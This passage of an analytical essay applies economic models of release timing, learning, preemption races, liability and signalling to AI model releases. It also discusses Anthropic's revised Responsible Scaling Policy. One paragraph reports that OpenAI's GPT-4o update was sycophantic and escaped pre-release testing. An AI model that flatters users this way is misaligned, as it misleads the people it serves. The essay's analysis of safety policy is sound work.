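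A hosted AI model fits this reasoning even better than ordinary software, because users don't have to install anything. OpenAI's change to the system prompt reached users overnight. With downloadable weights, each user decides whether to switch to a corrected version, and those who want the harmful behaviour will keep the old one.

Arora and colleagues also find that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Their result concerns bugs that a later patch can remove, so it doesn't rule out the common worry that AI companies release too early. A patch cannot undo a break-in, and the victims may never have been the company's customers.

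### Does waiting teach anything?

In the example so far, we have assumed that a test can reveal harm before release. Economists disagree about whether society can learn what it needs to know about AI without using it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how productive the technology has become. When the two technologies suit a sector equally well, a planner acting for society should let it switch when

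*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*c* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, *c* is the damage per unit of output, and *ρ* is the discount rate. The bracket contains the future output from the old technology that a sector loses if it cannot switch back, plus the amount by which future damage exceeds what the new technology still produces.

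If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. If sectors might be unable to switch back, the planner has to wait until enough years without a disaster have lowered *μ*. Faster growth of the new technology can lengthen the wait, because it makes *ρ* − *g*ₙ smaller and the future damage larger. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, Acemoglu and Lensman limit this result to cases where the damage is both large and proportional to productivity.

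The model's illustration uses a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives, a 50% chance of getting stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In the 2.6% case, the formula implies that only about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years and 29% after 30.

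These numbers depend heavily on the starting point. The two technologies begin equally productive, so after ten years the new one is only about 6% better and the loss from waiting is small. A developer whose customers would gain a great deal from a model today loses much more by waiting.

Companies in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since the uses that harm society most can be among the safest for the company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, failing that, a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the technology has proved relatively safe.

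Their planner learns as much in a year when nobody uses the new technology as in a year when everyone does. They assume this mostly for simplicity and acknowledge that early adoption might increase the risk or help people learn. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

In Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period and, if the AI is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The probability of harm is *μ*. If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so a planner who adopts nothing learns nothing. If the planner can withdraw the AI after bad news, full adoption is worth

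(*b* − *μd*) + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

The first part is the expected payoff in the first period. The second is the benefit of continuing if no harm has appeared, multiplied by *δ*, the value today of one unit in the next period. The total is positive when *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff in its proof gives a plus.) Without learning, *μ* would have to be below *b*/*d*. With a benefit of 1, damage of 5 and a *δ* of 0.9, learning raises the limit from 20% to 32%. When *μ* is between those two figures, finding out whether the AI is safe is worth an expected loss in the first period.

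Gans contrasts this learning by doing with "lab learning", in which tests can find harm before anybody adopts the AI. The table shows the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period, using the same numbers and assuming that lab tests detect a harmful technology 70% of the time.

| Probability of harm | Learning from use, can withdraw | Learning from use, cannot withdraw | Lab learning, can withdraw | Lab learning, cannot withdraw |
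|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| 22% | 100% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions and gives the most cautious answers, while the first gives the least cautious. In the second, a planner who expects AI to be beneficial should hold back some adoption, and a slightly pessimistic planner should allow some adoption in order to learn.

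The case for acting early therefore holds only if use reveals the harm, someone can stop it afterwards, and the damage in the meantime is tolerable. If *d* were 100 instead of 5, the limit on *μ* in the first column would fall from 32% to just under 2%. The case for waiting holds only if tests or time can reveal the harm without wide use, and adoption is hard to reverse.

A developer should ask these questions about each harm separately. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model finds software flaws. They will struggle to predict how it changes students' motivation over several years because, as Gans argues, laboratory tests can reveal direct effects but not how people adapt to them.

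OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update, but a better test might have. The test results had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, which it later promised to add. The possibility that better testing would have revealed the fault weakens the case for releasing a model to learn about its harms.

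Someone also needs a reason to gather the information. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, point out that neither model lets the firm or the regulator choose strategically how much to learn. In their own model, a firm divides its resources between finishing a product and investigating its harms, while the regulator can investigate only after launch. If the regulator can fine the firm only with proof of harm and otherwise leaves the product on sale, the firm gains nothing by finding the harm. A delay under such rules may produce no safety information unless the developer has another reason to investigate.

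### Learning from a finished but unreleased system

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that researchers can make their fastest progress on safety after an AI far more capable than people exists but before it is fully deployed. Researchers can study only its forerunners until it exists, but then they can test the system itself and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom assumes that safety then improves very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. For many parameter values in Bostrom's model, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

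The calculation counts only the interests of people alive today (a person-affecting view). They have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching at once is better than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the probability that the AI kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97%.

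A delay can still be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. In the basic version without discounting, when the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year raises life expectancy if it cuts that risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points. The threshold is this high because about 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of safety progress, because very slow progress doesn't meet the threshold from the start and very fast progress soon leaves little risk to remove.

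The 97% depends on the premise and on the size of the promised gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. Counting the remaining years of people alive today leaves out any concern they may have for whether their children flourish and humanity survives them. The calculation also leaves out outcomes worse than death. Bostrom does not present this view as the whole of ethics. He notes that earlier work of his, which gave weight to future generations, found that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

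One of Bostrom's results is useful even without the person-affecting premise. When tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the developer should choose a rule for launching early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, instead of setting a fixed date.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, combine testing before release with learning afterwards. A firm first pays for tests of a product that may be good or bad for society. After release, use of the product provides more evidence at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm until it is withdrawn. The best policy sets three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. Before release, society should abandon the product if the probability falls to the lowest threshold and release it if the probability rises to the highest. After release,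 society should withdraw the product if the probability falls to the middle threshold.

The same evidence can therefore be too weak to justify releasing a product but strong enough to justify keeping it on the market. Before release, the developer can improve its decision by testing more without exposing anyone to harm, whereas withdrawing a released product permanently ends the learning in this model. If the gains and losses in the running example build up gradually, the withdrawal threshold lies somewhat below the developer's 60% break-even point, because later evidence may be more favourable.

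A firm that earns the same from a good product as from a bad one would release at once and never withdraw. Henry and colleagues compare three ways to correct this: making the firm pay for harm (liability), ordering it to withdraw, and requiring approval before release. If the firm captures all the social benefit of a good product, full liability for the harm of a bad one leads it to make the best decisions. But if much of the benefit goes to others, full liability discourages useful testing and makes the firm withdraw too early. The regulator should drop liability and set lenient standards for approval and withdrawal if this outside benefit is large enough. When it is small, the regulator should keep the standards that are best for society and use liability to stop the firm from testing unpromising products for too long.

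If testing is cheap, the threat of a withdrawal order also makes a firm release later than it would under liability that leads to withdrawal at the same point. Stronger evidence at launch means a longer expected time on the market. This suggests that a government able to shut down AI models could encourage more testing, but only if developers know what evidence would trigger an order. The June 2026 suspension gave them little guidance on that.

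This model assumes that a release can be withdrawn completely and at no cost, which fits a hosted service better than published weights. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become known only once they are under way. They find conditions under which a regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider its approval. With published weights, reconsidering would achieve little anyway, because the release cannot be fully undone.

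## Allowing for rivals who may release first

So far the developer in the running example has had no competitors. Suppose now that a rival is close to finishing a similar model. With probability *q*, the rival releases first while the developer is still testing, and a safe model is then worth only 40 to the developer instead of 100. Waiting a quarter for the perfect test is now worth

0.9 × 0.8 × (100 − 60*q*) = 72 − 43.2*q*

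Releasing today is still worth 50, so the developer should wait for the perfect test only if *q* is below about 0.51. For the imperfect test, the limit is about 0.17, so a one-in-five chance of losing the lead is enough to make waiting a mistake. If internal use offsets half the cost of delay, the limit for the perfect test rises slightly, to 0.57.

These limits assume that a developer who releases today beats the rival. If both released today and a safe model was then worth 70 to each, releasing would be worth 0.8 × 70 − 30 = 26, less than the 28.8 from taking the perfect test and coming second. A developer that is sure its rival will release today therefore does better to let the rival go first.

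If a harmful model also does 300 of harm to other people, on top of the developer's own loss of 150, releasing today is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 450 = −10 to society. Waiting for the perfect test avoids the harm and is worth at least 28.8, even if the rival is certain to release first. The true figure is probably higher, because the rival gains part of what the developer loses. Waiting is therefore better for society at every *q*. Without a rival, the developer would have waited too, so in this example competition puts the developer's interest in conflict with everyone else's.

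### Why the race starts early

A developer can't treat *q* as a fixed number, because the rival's release date depends on what the rival expects the developer to do. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied this problem for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, explains their argument for the case of two identical firms and a technology that becomes cheaper over time.

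The leader's payoff is what a firm earns by adopting first on a given date, if the other firm then follows at its most profitable time. The follower's payoff is what that other firm earns. At the start, adoption is so expensive that following pays more. Later, leading pays more because the leader's period without competition is worth more than the extra cost of adopting first.

Suppose one firm plans to adopt on the date that would be best for a leader. The other can take the lead by adopting a day earlier, at almost no cost. The first firm then does better by adopting a day before that, and so on. This process, called preemption, moves the first adoption back to the earliest date on which the payoffs from leading and following are equal, because before that date each firm would rather follow. One firm leads on that date and the other follows much later, but both earn the same, so the whole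 advantage of being first is lost.

The argument assumes that firms can see each other's moves and cannot commit to a date in advance. If both had to fix their dates at the start, the leader would keep its advantage. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that when a firm gains little by preempting its rival, both firms can adopt late and at the same time, which is the best symmetric outcome for them. With more than two firms, payoffs are not always equal.

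A race can also turn into a waiting game. In one model that Hoppe describes, the first adoption shows everyone whether the technology is any good, and if success is unlikely enough, each firm wants the other to go first. A rival's release could also reveal whether AI models of a certain kind are harmful. In the running example, if the release revealed this with certainty and in time, the limit on *q* for the imperfect test would rise from 0.17 to 0.24.

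The advantage of being first is also easy to overestimate. Hoppe cites research on 50 markets by Golder and Tellis, who found that late movers were more successful on average and that almost half of the pioneers failed. Earlier studies left out many of the failures. A developer should have specific evidence, such as customers who would find it hard to switch, before assuming that coming second would cut a model's value from 100 to 40.

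### A race between two AI developers

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies preemption to AI. Two firms develop models whose quality after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*γt*), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. A firm earns its model's quality times its market share, discounted at rate *r*. The first firm to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%, but if they release together, each gets half. The harm to society is the square of the gap between the model's quality and 1. Qi sets *γ* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

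A monopolist would develop the model until its quality growth slowed to 10% per unit of time. That happens at time ln 11, or 2.40, when quality has reached 0.91. A planner who also counts the harm would wait until 2.64.

With two firms, the follower has nobody left to race once the leader has released, so it waits until *t* = 2.40. Its discounted payoff is 0.3 × 0.715 = 0.215. Leading gives the same payoff at *t* = 0.38, so the first firm releases then, when its quality is only 0.32, about a third of what it could eventually reach.

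This date depends heavily on the first mover's market share. With the same formula, a 55% share would delay the first release to about 1.05, and a 90% share would bring it forward to about 0.08.

Although the monopolist ignores the harm, it releases almost as late as the planner, so nearly all the damage in this example comes from the race. This is because Qi assumes that the work that makes a model better also makes it safer, so a monopolist removes most of the harm just by pursuing quality. That assumption suits faults such as unreliable answers, but not abilities such as finding software flaws.

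### Would both firms release together?

Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38 and so predicts that AI releases will cluster, but the payoffs do not support this. If one firm releases at 0.38, the other earns 0.153 by releasing at the same time and 0.215 by following at 2.40. The second firm should therefore wait, leaving a gap of about two units of time between the releases. Qi also calculates the 0.38 by assuming that the follower waits until 2.40.

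Changing the numbers would not help, because at the date when the race ends, a firm earns as much by following as by leading with 70% of the market, so following must earn it more than sharing the market equally.

Releases do cluster if something stops both firms from releasing before about 0.61. By then, a firm gains more by releasing immediately and taking half the market than by waiting to release a better model with a 30% share, so both release as soon as they can. A common safety standard could delay both firms in this way, as could a new generation of chips that both need.

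Having more than two firms can also produce clustering. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, show that the race to be second can be so intense that the leader would be alone in the market only briefly. Going first is then not worth the extra cost, so the first two firms invest at the same time.

The same reasoning casts doubt on Qi's claim that more competitors always cause earlier releases, which would make a concentrated AI industry safer. In Qi's model, the first firm keeps 70% of the market however many rivals follow, and the followers split the rest. Extra firms therefore reduce the reward for following but not for leading. *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) studies a Cournot market, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and finds that adding competitors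 beyond two does not bring the first entry forward. Qi's result is thus a weak argument for letting AI companies merge.

### Standards, taxes, commitments and delays

Qi compares four policies by welfare, defined as the combined value of both models minus the harm. The original figures assume that both firms release together whenever they race, so the last column gives welfare recalculated with one leader and one follower where the payoffs require it.

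| Policy | First release, according to Qi | Welfare, according to Qi | Welfare, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory delay of 0.19 | 0.38 | −1.14 | 0.06 |
| No policy | 0.38 | −0.59 | 0.06 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Credible commitments to wait | 2.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The correction halves the loss from having no policy, because only one of the two models is released in poor condition. It does not change the ranking of the tax, the commitments and the standard.

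**Minimum standards.** A standard forbids release until a model's quality reaches 0.93, which takes until time 2.64. Neither firm can then gain by hurrying, and both release as soon as their models pass. However, quality is hard to measure. Qi notes that the European Union has struggled to write technical standards for its AI Act, and that a vague standard may only delay release. Firms may also release earlier in countries without the standard.

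A tax makes each firm pay for the harm its model causes, but each firm still wants to release first. The first release therefore moves only from 0.38 to 0.78.

**Commitments.** Two firms that both keep a promise to wait until 2.40 earn 0.358 each. If one instead releases just before the other, it earns 0.501. The commitment is therefore credible only if breaking it costs a firm at least 0.143, or 40% of what it would earn by keeping it. Otherwise the firms ignore their promises and the race returns to 0.38.

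**Mandatory delays.** Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes AI less safe. Under this policy, a firm announces that its model is finished, stops developing it and waits for a period *Δ* before release. Qi argues that firms would announce *Δ* earlier, so they would still release at 0.38 but with a less developed model.

This does not follow either. The delay multiplies the leader's and the follower's payoffs by the same factor, e^(−*rΔ*), so they are still equal on the same date. The firms announce at 0.38 and the first release comes at 0.38 + *Δ*, with the same quality as before. Qi's proof correctly cancels the common factor but then moves the announcement date anyway. With the corrected figures, a short delay barely changes welfare.

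The claim would hold if something outside the race fixed the release date. For example, if a government planned to choose its AI supplier on a certain day, a firm facing a three-month review would have to submit its model three months earlier, in a less finished state.

Qi also states that a delay would improve quality if firms could keep developing their models during the wait, but this is true only of delays longer than 0.38, which would work like a minimum development time. A shorter delay would change nothing, because firms could announce earlier and still release at 0.38. A regulator who wants a waiting period to improve models therefore has to make it longer than the time firms would have taken anyway, and let firms keep developing during it.

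### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

In the running example, a larger harm makes a lone developer more cautious. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that this effect disappears in a race if the harm would strike everyone. The paper considers two sides, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S*. If the system is not safe, both sides lose *D*:

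leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected harm from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a side leads or follows, so it cancels when the side compares the two payoffs. Leading is better than following once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], which does not depend on *D*. But leading has a positive expected value only once *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*], which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. Within it, each side would deploy a system that it expects to do more harm than good, because it expects to be even worse off if the other side deploys first.

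Suppose the system is safe with probability 0.8, a catastrophe costs each side 150, deployment costs 10 and the winner takes the whole prize, *V*. Leading is better than following when *V* is above 12.5, but its expected value is positive only when *V* is above 50. If a catastrophe costs each side 300 instead, the second threshold rises to 87.5 and the first stays at 12.5.

Tan therefore expects "warning shots" (disasters short of a global catastrophe) to do little to slow the race. They may convince both sides that *D* is larger, but *D* has no effect on which side wants to lead. A warning shot could even speed up the race if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If the rival's system would be safe with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8, the first threshold falls from 12.5 to 3.1, and it falls further as *D* rises.

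But a disaster may also make people less confident that their own system is safe. If *π* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 for both sides, the first threshold doubles to 25. Tan accepts that a warning shot could also work by persuading governments to change the payoffs.

### What the result depends on

The cancellation depends above all on the assumption that if one side holds back, the other will deploy. Suppose instead that the other side deploys with probability *ρ*, and that otherwise nobody does. If the winner takes everything, deploying is better than holding back when *V* is above

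[*I* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*

With the numbers above, this threshold is 12.5 if the rival is certain to deploy, 31.25 if it has an even chance of deploying, and 50 if it is certain to hold back. The size of the catastrophe therefore does deter a side that thinks its own restraint might prevent a deployment. Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, in which a larger disaster makes a first strike less attractive. The formula for a first strike is the one above with *ρ* = 0, so the contrast comes from what each side expects the other to do.

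Both sides could also avoid the suicide region if each expected the other to wait, because deploying there has a negative expected value. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the RAND Corporation similarly concluded that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas once a race is under way, each side assumes the other will accelerate. That claim is about what governments and companies believe, so the algebra can't establish it.

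Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time, but compares leading and following at the same moment. If the rival would deploy a safer system six months later, the two catastrophe terms would no longer cancel. The paper does not calculate the value of the option to wait, so it can't show that competition eliminates that value.

Finally, the result is strongest if the winner takes everything. This assumption may fit a system that gives its owner lasting military dominance, but it poorly fits an ordinary release by one of several companies whose customers can switch.

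### Liability and prize sharing

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make the side that deploys first bear an additional private loss if its system proves unsafe, so that the leader and the follower no longer face the same loss. The original paper's formula for the necessary liability gives zero when the winner takes everything, which is when the race is most intense, but the paper's own payoffs imply a liability of at least *D* in that case. The May 2026 version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, replaces the formula and sets the liability at 2*D*, so that the leader takes both sides' losses into account.

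Nobody could pay 2*D* after a global catastrophe, as Tan acknowledges. The revised paper therefore suggests that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The deposit could be smaller than the liability because an uncertified developer would lose it whether or not the system failed. In the numerical example, a deposit of 60 has the same effect as a liability of 300. A developer may still decide that winning is worth losing the deposit.

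The other proposal is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, an agreement to distribute extreme profits from AI. In the example, the follower would need about 43% of the value to remove the incentive to deploy too early. This share approaches one half as the catastrophe grows. Rivals that distrust each other enough to race would find such an agreement hard to reach.

Checks on how far each side has progressed can also help while the rival is clearly behind, because the leader then has time to wait. Tan warns that they may have the opposite effect near the end of the race, because a side that learns it is about to lose may rush to deploy.

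### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Voluntary promises to wait are the least demanding way out of a race, and the best-known one, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, changed in 2026. The policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

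Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, no longer makes that promise unconditionally. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. An appendix lists two situations in which Anthropic will still delay development and deployment:

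- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

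The policy's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The policy adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

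Qi sees the revision as direct confirmation that voluntary commitments break down under competition, and quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone". Competition was clearly one cause, but Anthropic's other reasons would have made the old policy hard to apply even without rivals. The episode is therefore weaker evidence for Qi's model than it first appears.

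People who valued the old policy because it bound the company have a stronger objection. A promise that ends when a rival catches up offers no protection when the temptation to release early is greatest. In the running example, the new policy would make the developer wait when *q* is low, but the developer would have wanted to wait for the perfect test then anyway. It requires no delay when *q* is high and the rival is careless. In the new policy's defence, the old promise was never fully binding, since Anthropic could always revise the policy and eventually did.

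The second condition may be more useful. If each developer promises to be careful as long as the others are, none has to fear losing the market to a careless rival because it held back. Such promises could support the outcome in which everyone waits, but only if developers can check each other's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds and will have to use its own judgement. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

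## Judging what outsiders infer from an early or late release

The running example now has two developers, one careful and one careless, that would both release today if nobody were watching. As before, waiting a quarter for the perfect test changes each developer's payoff by 0.2 times the loss it expects to bear, minus 8. The careful developer counts 20 of the loss as its own, so waiting leaves it 4 worse off. The careless one counts none of the loss, so waiting leaves it 8 worse off.

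Now suppose a developer gains 6 if outsiders think it is careful, for example because customers trust it more. Pausing would leave the careful developer 2 better off and the careless one 2 worse off. Only the careful one pauses, so outsiders are right to treat a pause as a sign of care. Outsiders can tell the two apart this way only if the reward is more than the pause costs the careful developer (4) and less than it costs the careless one (8).

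### Pauses that reveal something else

A reward for pausing can attract developers that are behind schedule, whether or not they are careful. Suppose a pause costs 10 to a developer with a finished model and customers waiting, and 2 to one that is behind schedule and could not release yet anyway. With a reward of 6, only the late developer pauses. Outsiders can then infer that its model is not ready, but not how careful the developer is.

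Outsiders may not know whether a developer that pauses has a finished model or is running late. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and pausing with a finished model still costs them 4 and other developers 8, while late developers of both kinds pay only 2. If a fifth of developers are late, five out of six that pause are careful, and the reward for pausing falls in proportion, from 6 to 5. That still covers the careful developer's cost. If more than half are late, the reward falls below 4, and careful developers with finished models no longer gain by pausing.

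Internal use of the model also weakens the signal. If it offsets half the cost of delay, as in the earlier example, a pause costs the careful developer nothing and the careless one only 4. A careless developer would now pause if outsiders took every pause as proof of care. But if all careless developers paused, a pause would be worth only 3, less than it costs them, so they would stop. In equilibrium half of them pause. One pause in three then comes from a careless developer, which lowers the reward to 4, equal to the careless developer's cost.

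### Acting early to look strong, or late to look weak

*Real options signaling games with applications to corporate finance* (Grenadier and Malenko, 2011) combines this reasoning with the option to wait. In the model, a decision-maker holds a real option on a project and knows the project's value, which outsiders do not know. The decision-maker receives a share of that value, plus an amount that depends on what outsiders believe the value is.

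Outsiders take earlier action as a sign of a better project. For example, an oil company that knows its well is rich will drill at a lower oil price instead of waiting for it to rise further. A decision-maker who benefits when outsiders think highly of the project acts too early, and one who benefits when they think poorly of it acts too late. Outsiders allow for this and still judge the project correctly, but the decision-maker cannot move to the best date without outsiders misjudging the project.

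The trigger formula can show how large the effect might be. In an example with zero drift, 20% volatility and a 10% discount rate, a release has an irreversible cost of 100. A weak model is worth the current level of demand, and a strong one twice that. If outsiders could tell them apart, each developer would release when its model was worth 156. The strong model would be released when demand reached 78, and the weak one when it reached 156.

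Suppose being thought strong is worth another 40. At a demand of 78, the weak developer could release immediately, lose 22 on the model and gain the 40, for a net gain of 18. Waiting is worth only 8 to it, so it would imitate the strong developer. To prevent this, the strong developer has to release earlier, at a demand of about 65, where imitating and waiting are equally good for the weak one. The strong model is then worth 130 instead of 156, so its developer gives up nearly half the margin over cost it would have earned by waiting until demand reached 78.

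The weak developer still waits until 156. Grenadier and Malenko similarly find that only the most extreme type keeps its ordinary trigger. They prove that a unique separating equilibrium exists under standard regularity conditions on how payoffs vary with type, timing and beliefs.

They apply the theory to four situations:

- A manager who cares about today's share price invests too early, to make the project look better.
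- A young venture capital firm takes a company public too early, to impress the investors it needs for its next fund.
- A manager who can divert some of a project's income invests too late, so that shareholders underestimate that income.
- A firm that knows a market is valuable enters too late, to delay a rival that is watching.

Watanabe's *Real Options and Signaling in Strategic Investment Games* describes a risk of entering a market early. A firm that knows demand is high wants to enter earlier than one that knows demand is low, but entering early reveals the high demand to its rival and brings the rival in sooner.

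An AI developer's incentive to release early or late depends on its audience. It might release early to impress investors, or delay so that a rival underestimates the market. Neither motive has anything to do with care. In Grenadier and Malenko's model, outsiders don't know the project's value, and a delay suggests that it is lower. In the running example, they don't know how much of the harm the developer takes into account, and a delay suggests that it takes more into account.

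Both audiences see the same date, so their reactions can offset each other. If investors' disappointment takes away 3 of the 6 that a careful developer gains by pausing, the remaining 3 is less than the 4 it loses by pausing, so the developer releases today. OpenAI had its largest frontier reinforcement-learning run on hold in August 2026, and Heath (2026) thought in *Will Anthropic slow down* that a listed company in the same position would have faced a strong market reaction.

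Some evidence suggests that companies change real investments to impress investors. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) uses a 2003 mutual fund scandal that put pressure on some companies' share prices for reasons outside their control. Companies in which the funds involved held larger stakes were more likely to cut research spending and so meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Those cuts were associated with better long-run performance, as expected if they signalled strength.

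The same companies were less likely to cut research when they beat the forecasts by a wide margin. Economists call this counter-signalling, where the strongest firms skip a costly signal because they do not need it. A developer with a long record of careful releases might skip a pause that a newcomer would need, so an immediate release does not prove carelessness.

### News that arrives during the wait

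While a developer waits, outsiders also learn from other sources, such as independent tests and leaks. Kolb (2015), in *Optimal entry timing*, studies a firm that knows its own strength and chooses when to enter a market while public news about that strength arrives. After it enters, an incumbent decides whether to compete or concede. If the public already thinks the entrant is probably strong, it enters whether it is strong or weak. If the public thinks it is probably weak, a strong firm enters and a weak one enters only with some probability. Between these two cases, there may be a range of public beliefs in which neither type enters.

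Failing to enter lowers a firm's reputation when that reputation is already low, but has no effect on a middling one. Kolb obtains this pattern by restricting how the incumbent may interpret unexpected moves. Roughly, the incumbent must attribute them to the type of firm with the most to gain from them.

As long as the players stay in the same equilibrium, slightly better news in this model always helps the entrant, strong or weak, and lowers total welfare. This result is about a contest for a market, so it is a poor argument against public safety tests, which also protect people outside the market.

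Sometimes the outsider holds the option, as in Kolb (2019), *Strategic real options*, where a buyer or regulator watches the news and decides when to accept an asset. The seller knows the asset's quality and can pay to wait, pay to improve it, or leave. A regulator deciding when to approve an AI model is in a similar position. Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, explain that in such models sellers of poor assets often give up with some probability after bad news. Outsiders therefore think better of the sellers who stay, which offsets part or all of the bad news. This only works if waiting is costly for the seller. In Kolb's version the seller can also improve the asset without the buyer seeing it, so a seller that stays may have a good asset or a repaired one.

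In Gryglewicz and Kolb's model, a firm either continues a costly practice or abandons it for good. A strong firm always continues. A weak firm earns more from continuing when its reputation is better and when the "stakes", a publicly visible measure of market conditions, are higher. When the stakes are high enough, both types continue and outsiders learn nothing. When the stakes fall to a new low, a weak firm may quit, so continuing improves a firm's reputation.

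In one of their examples, the weak firm earns 5*x* + *p* − 5.8 each period, where *x* is the stakes (1 on average) and *p* is the probability that outsiders assign to its being strong. One unit in the next period is worth 0.95 today. If the stakes fall to a new low *m*, the weak firm is just willing to continue when doing so raises its reputation to

*p* = 5.8 − 5(*m* + 0.95e^(−*m*))

For a firm that starts with a reputation of 40%, this gives:

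| Lowest stakes so far | Reputation of a firm that has continued |
|---|---|
| 0.51 or more | 40% |
| 0.4 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 91% |
| 0.1 or less | 100% |

If the stakes fall straight to 0.3, a weak firm has about an 81% chance of quitting. If it continues, its reputation stays at 78% until the stakes fall below 0.3, however many easier periods it gets through. When low stakes tend to persist, continuing is less attractive to the weak firm, and a firm that does continue gains even more reputation.

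An AI developer that delays releases for testing should earn little credit when it has no close rival and plenty of money, but more if it keeps doing so through the worst conditions it has yet faced. Gryglewicz and Kolb's main example is oil companies that invest in green projects. Several Canadian producers cut such spending in 2020, when oil prices were low.

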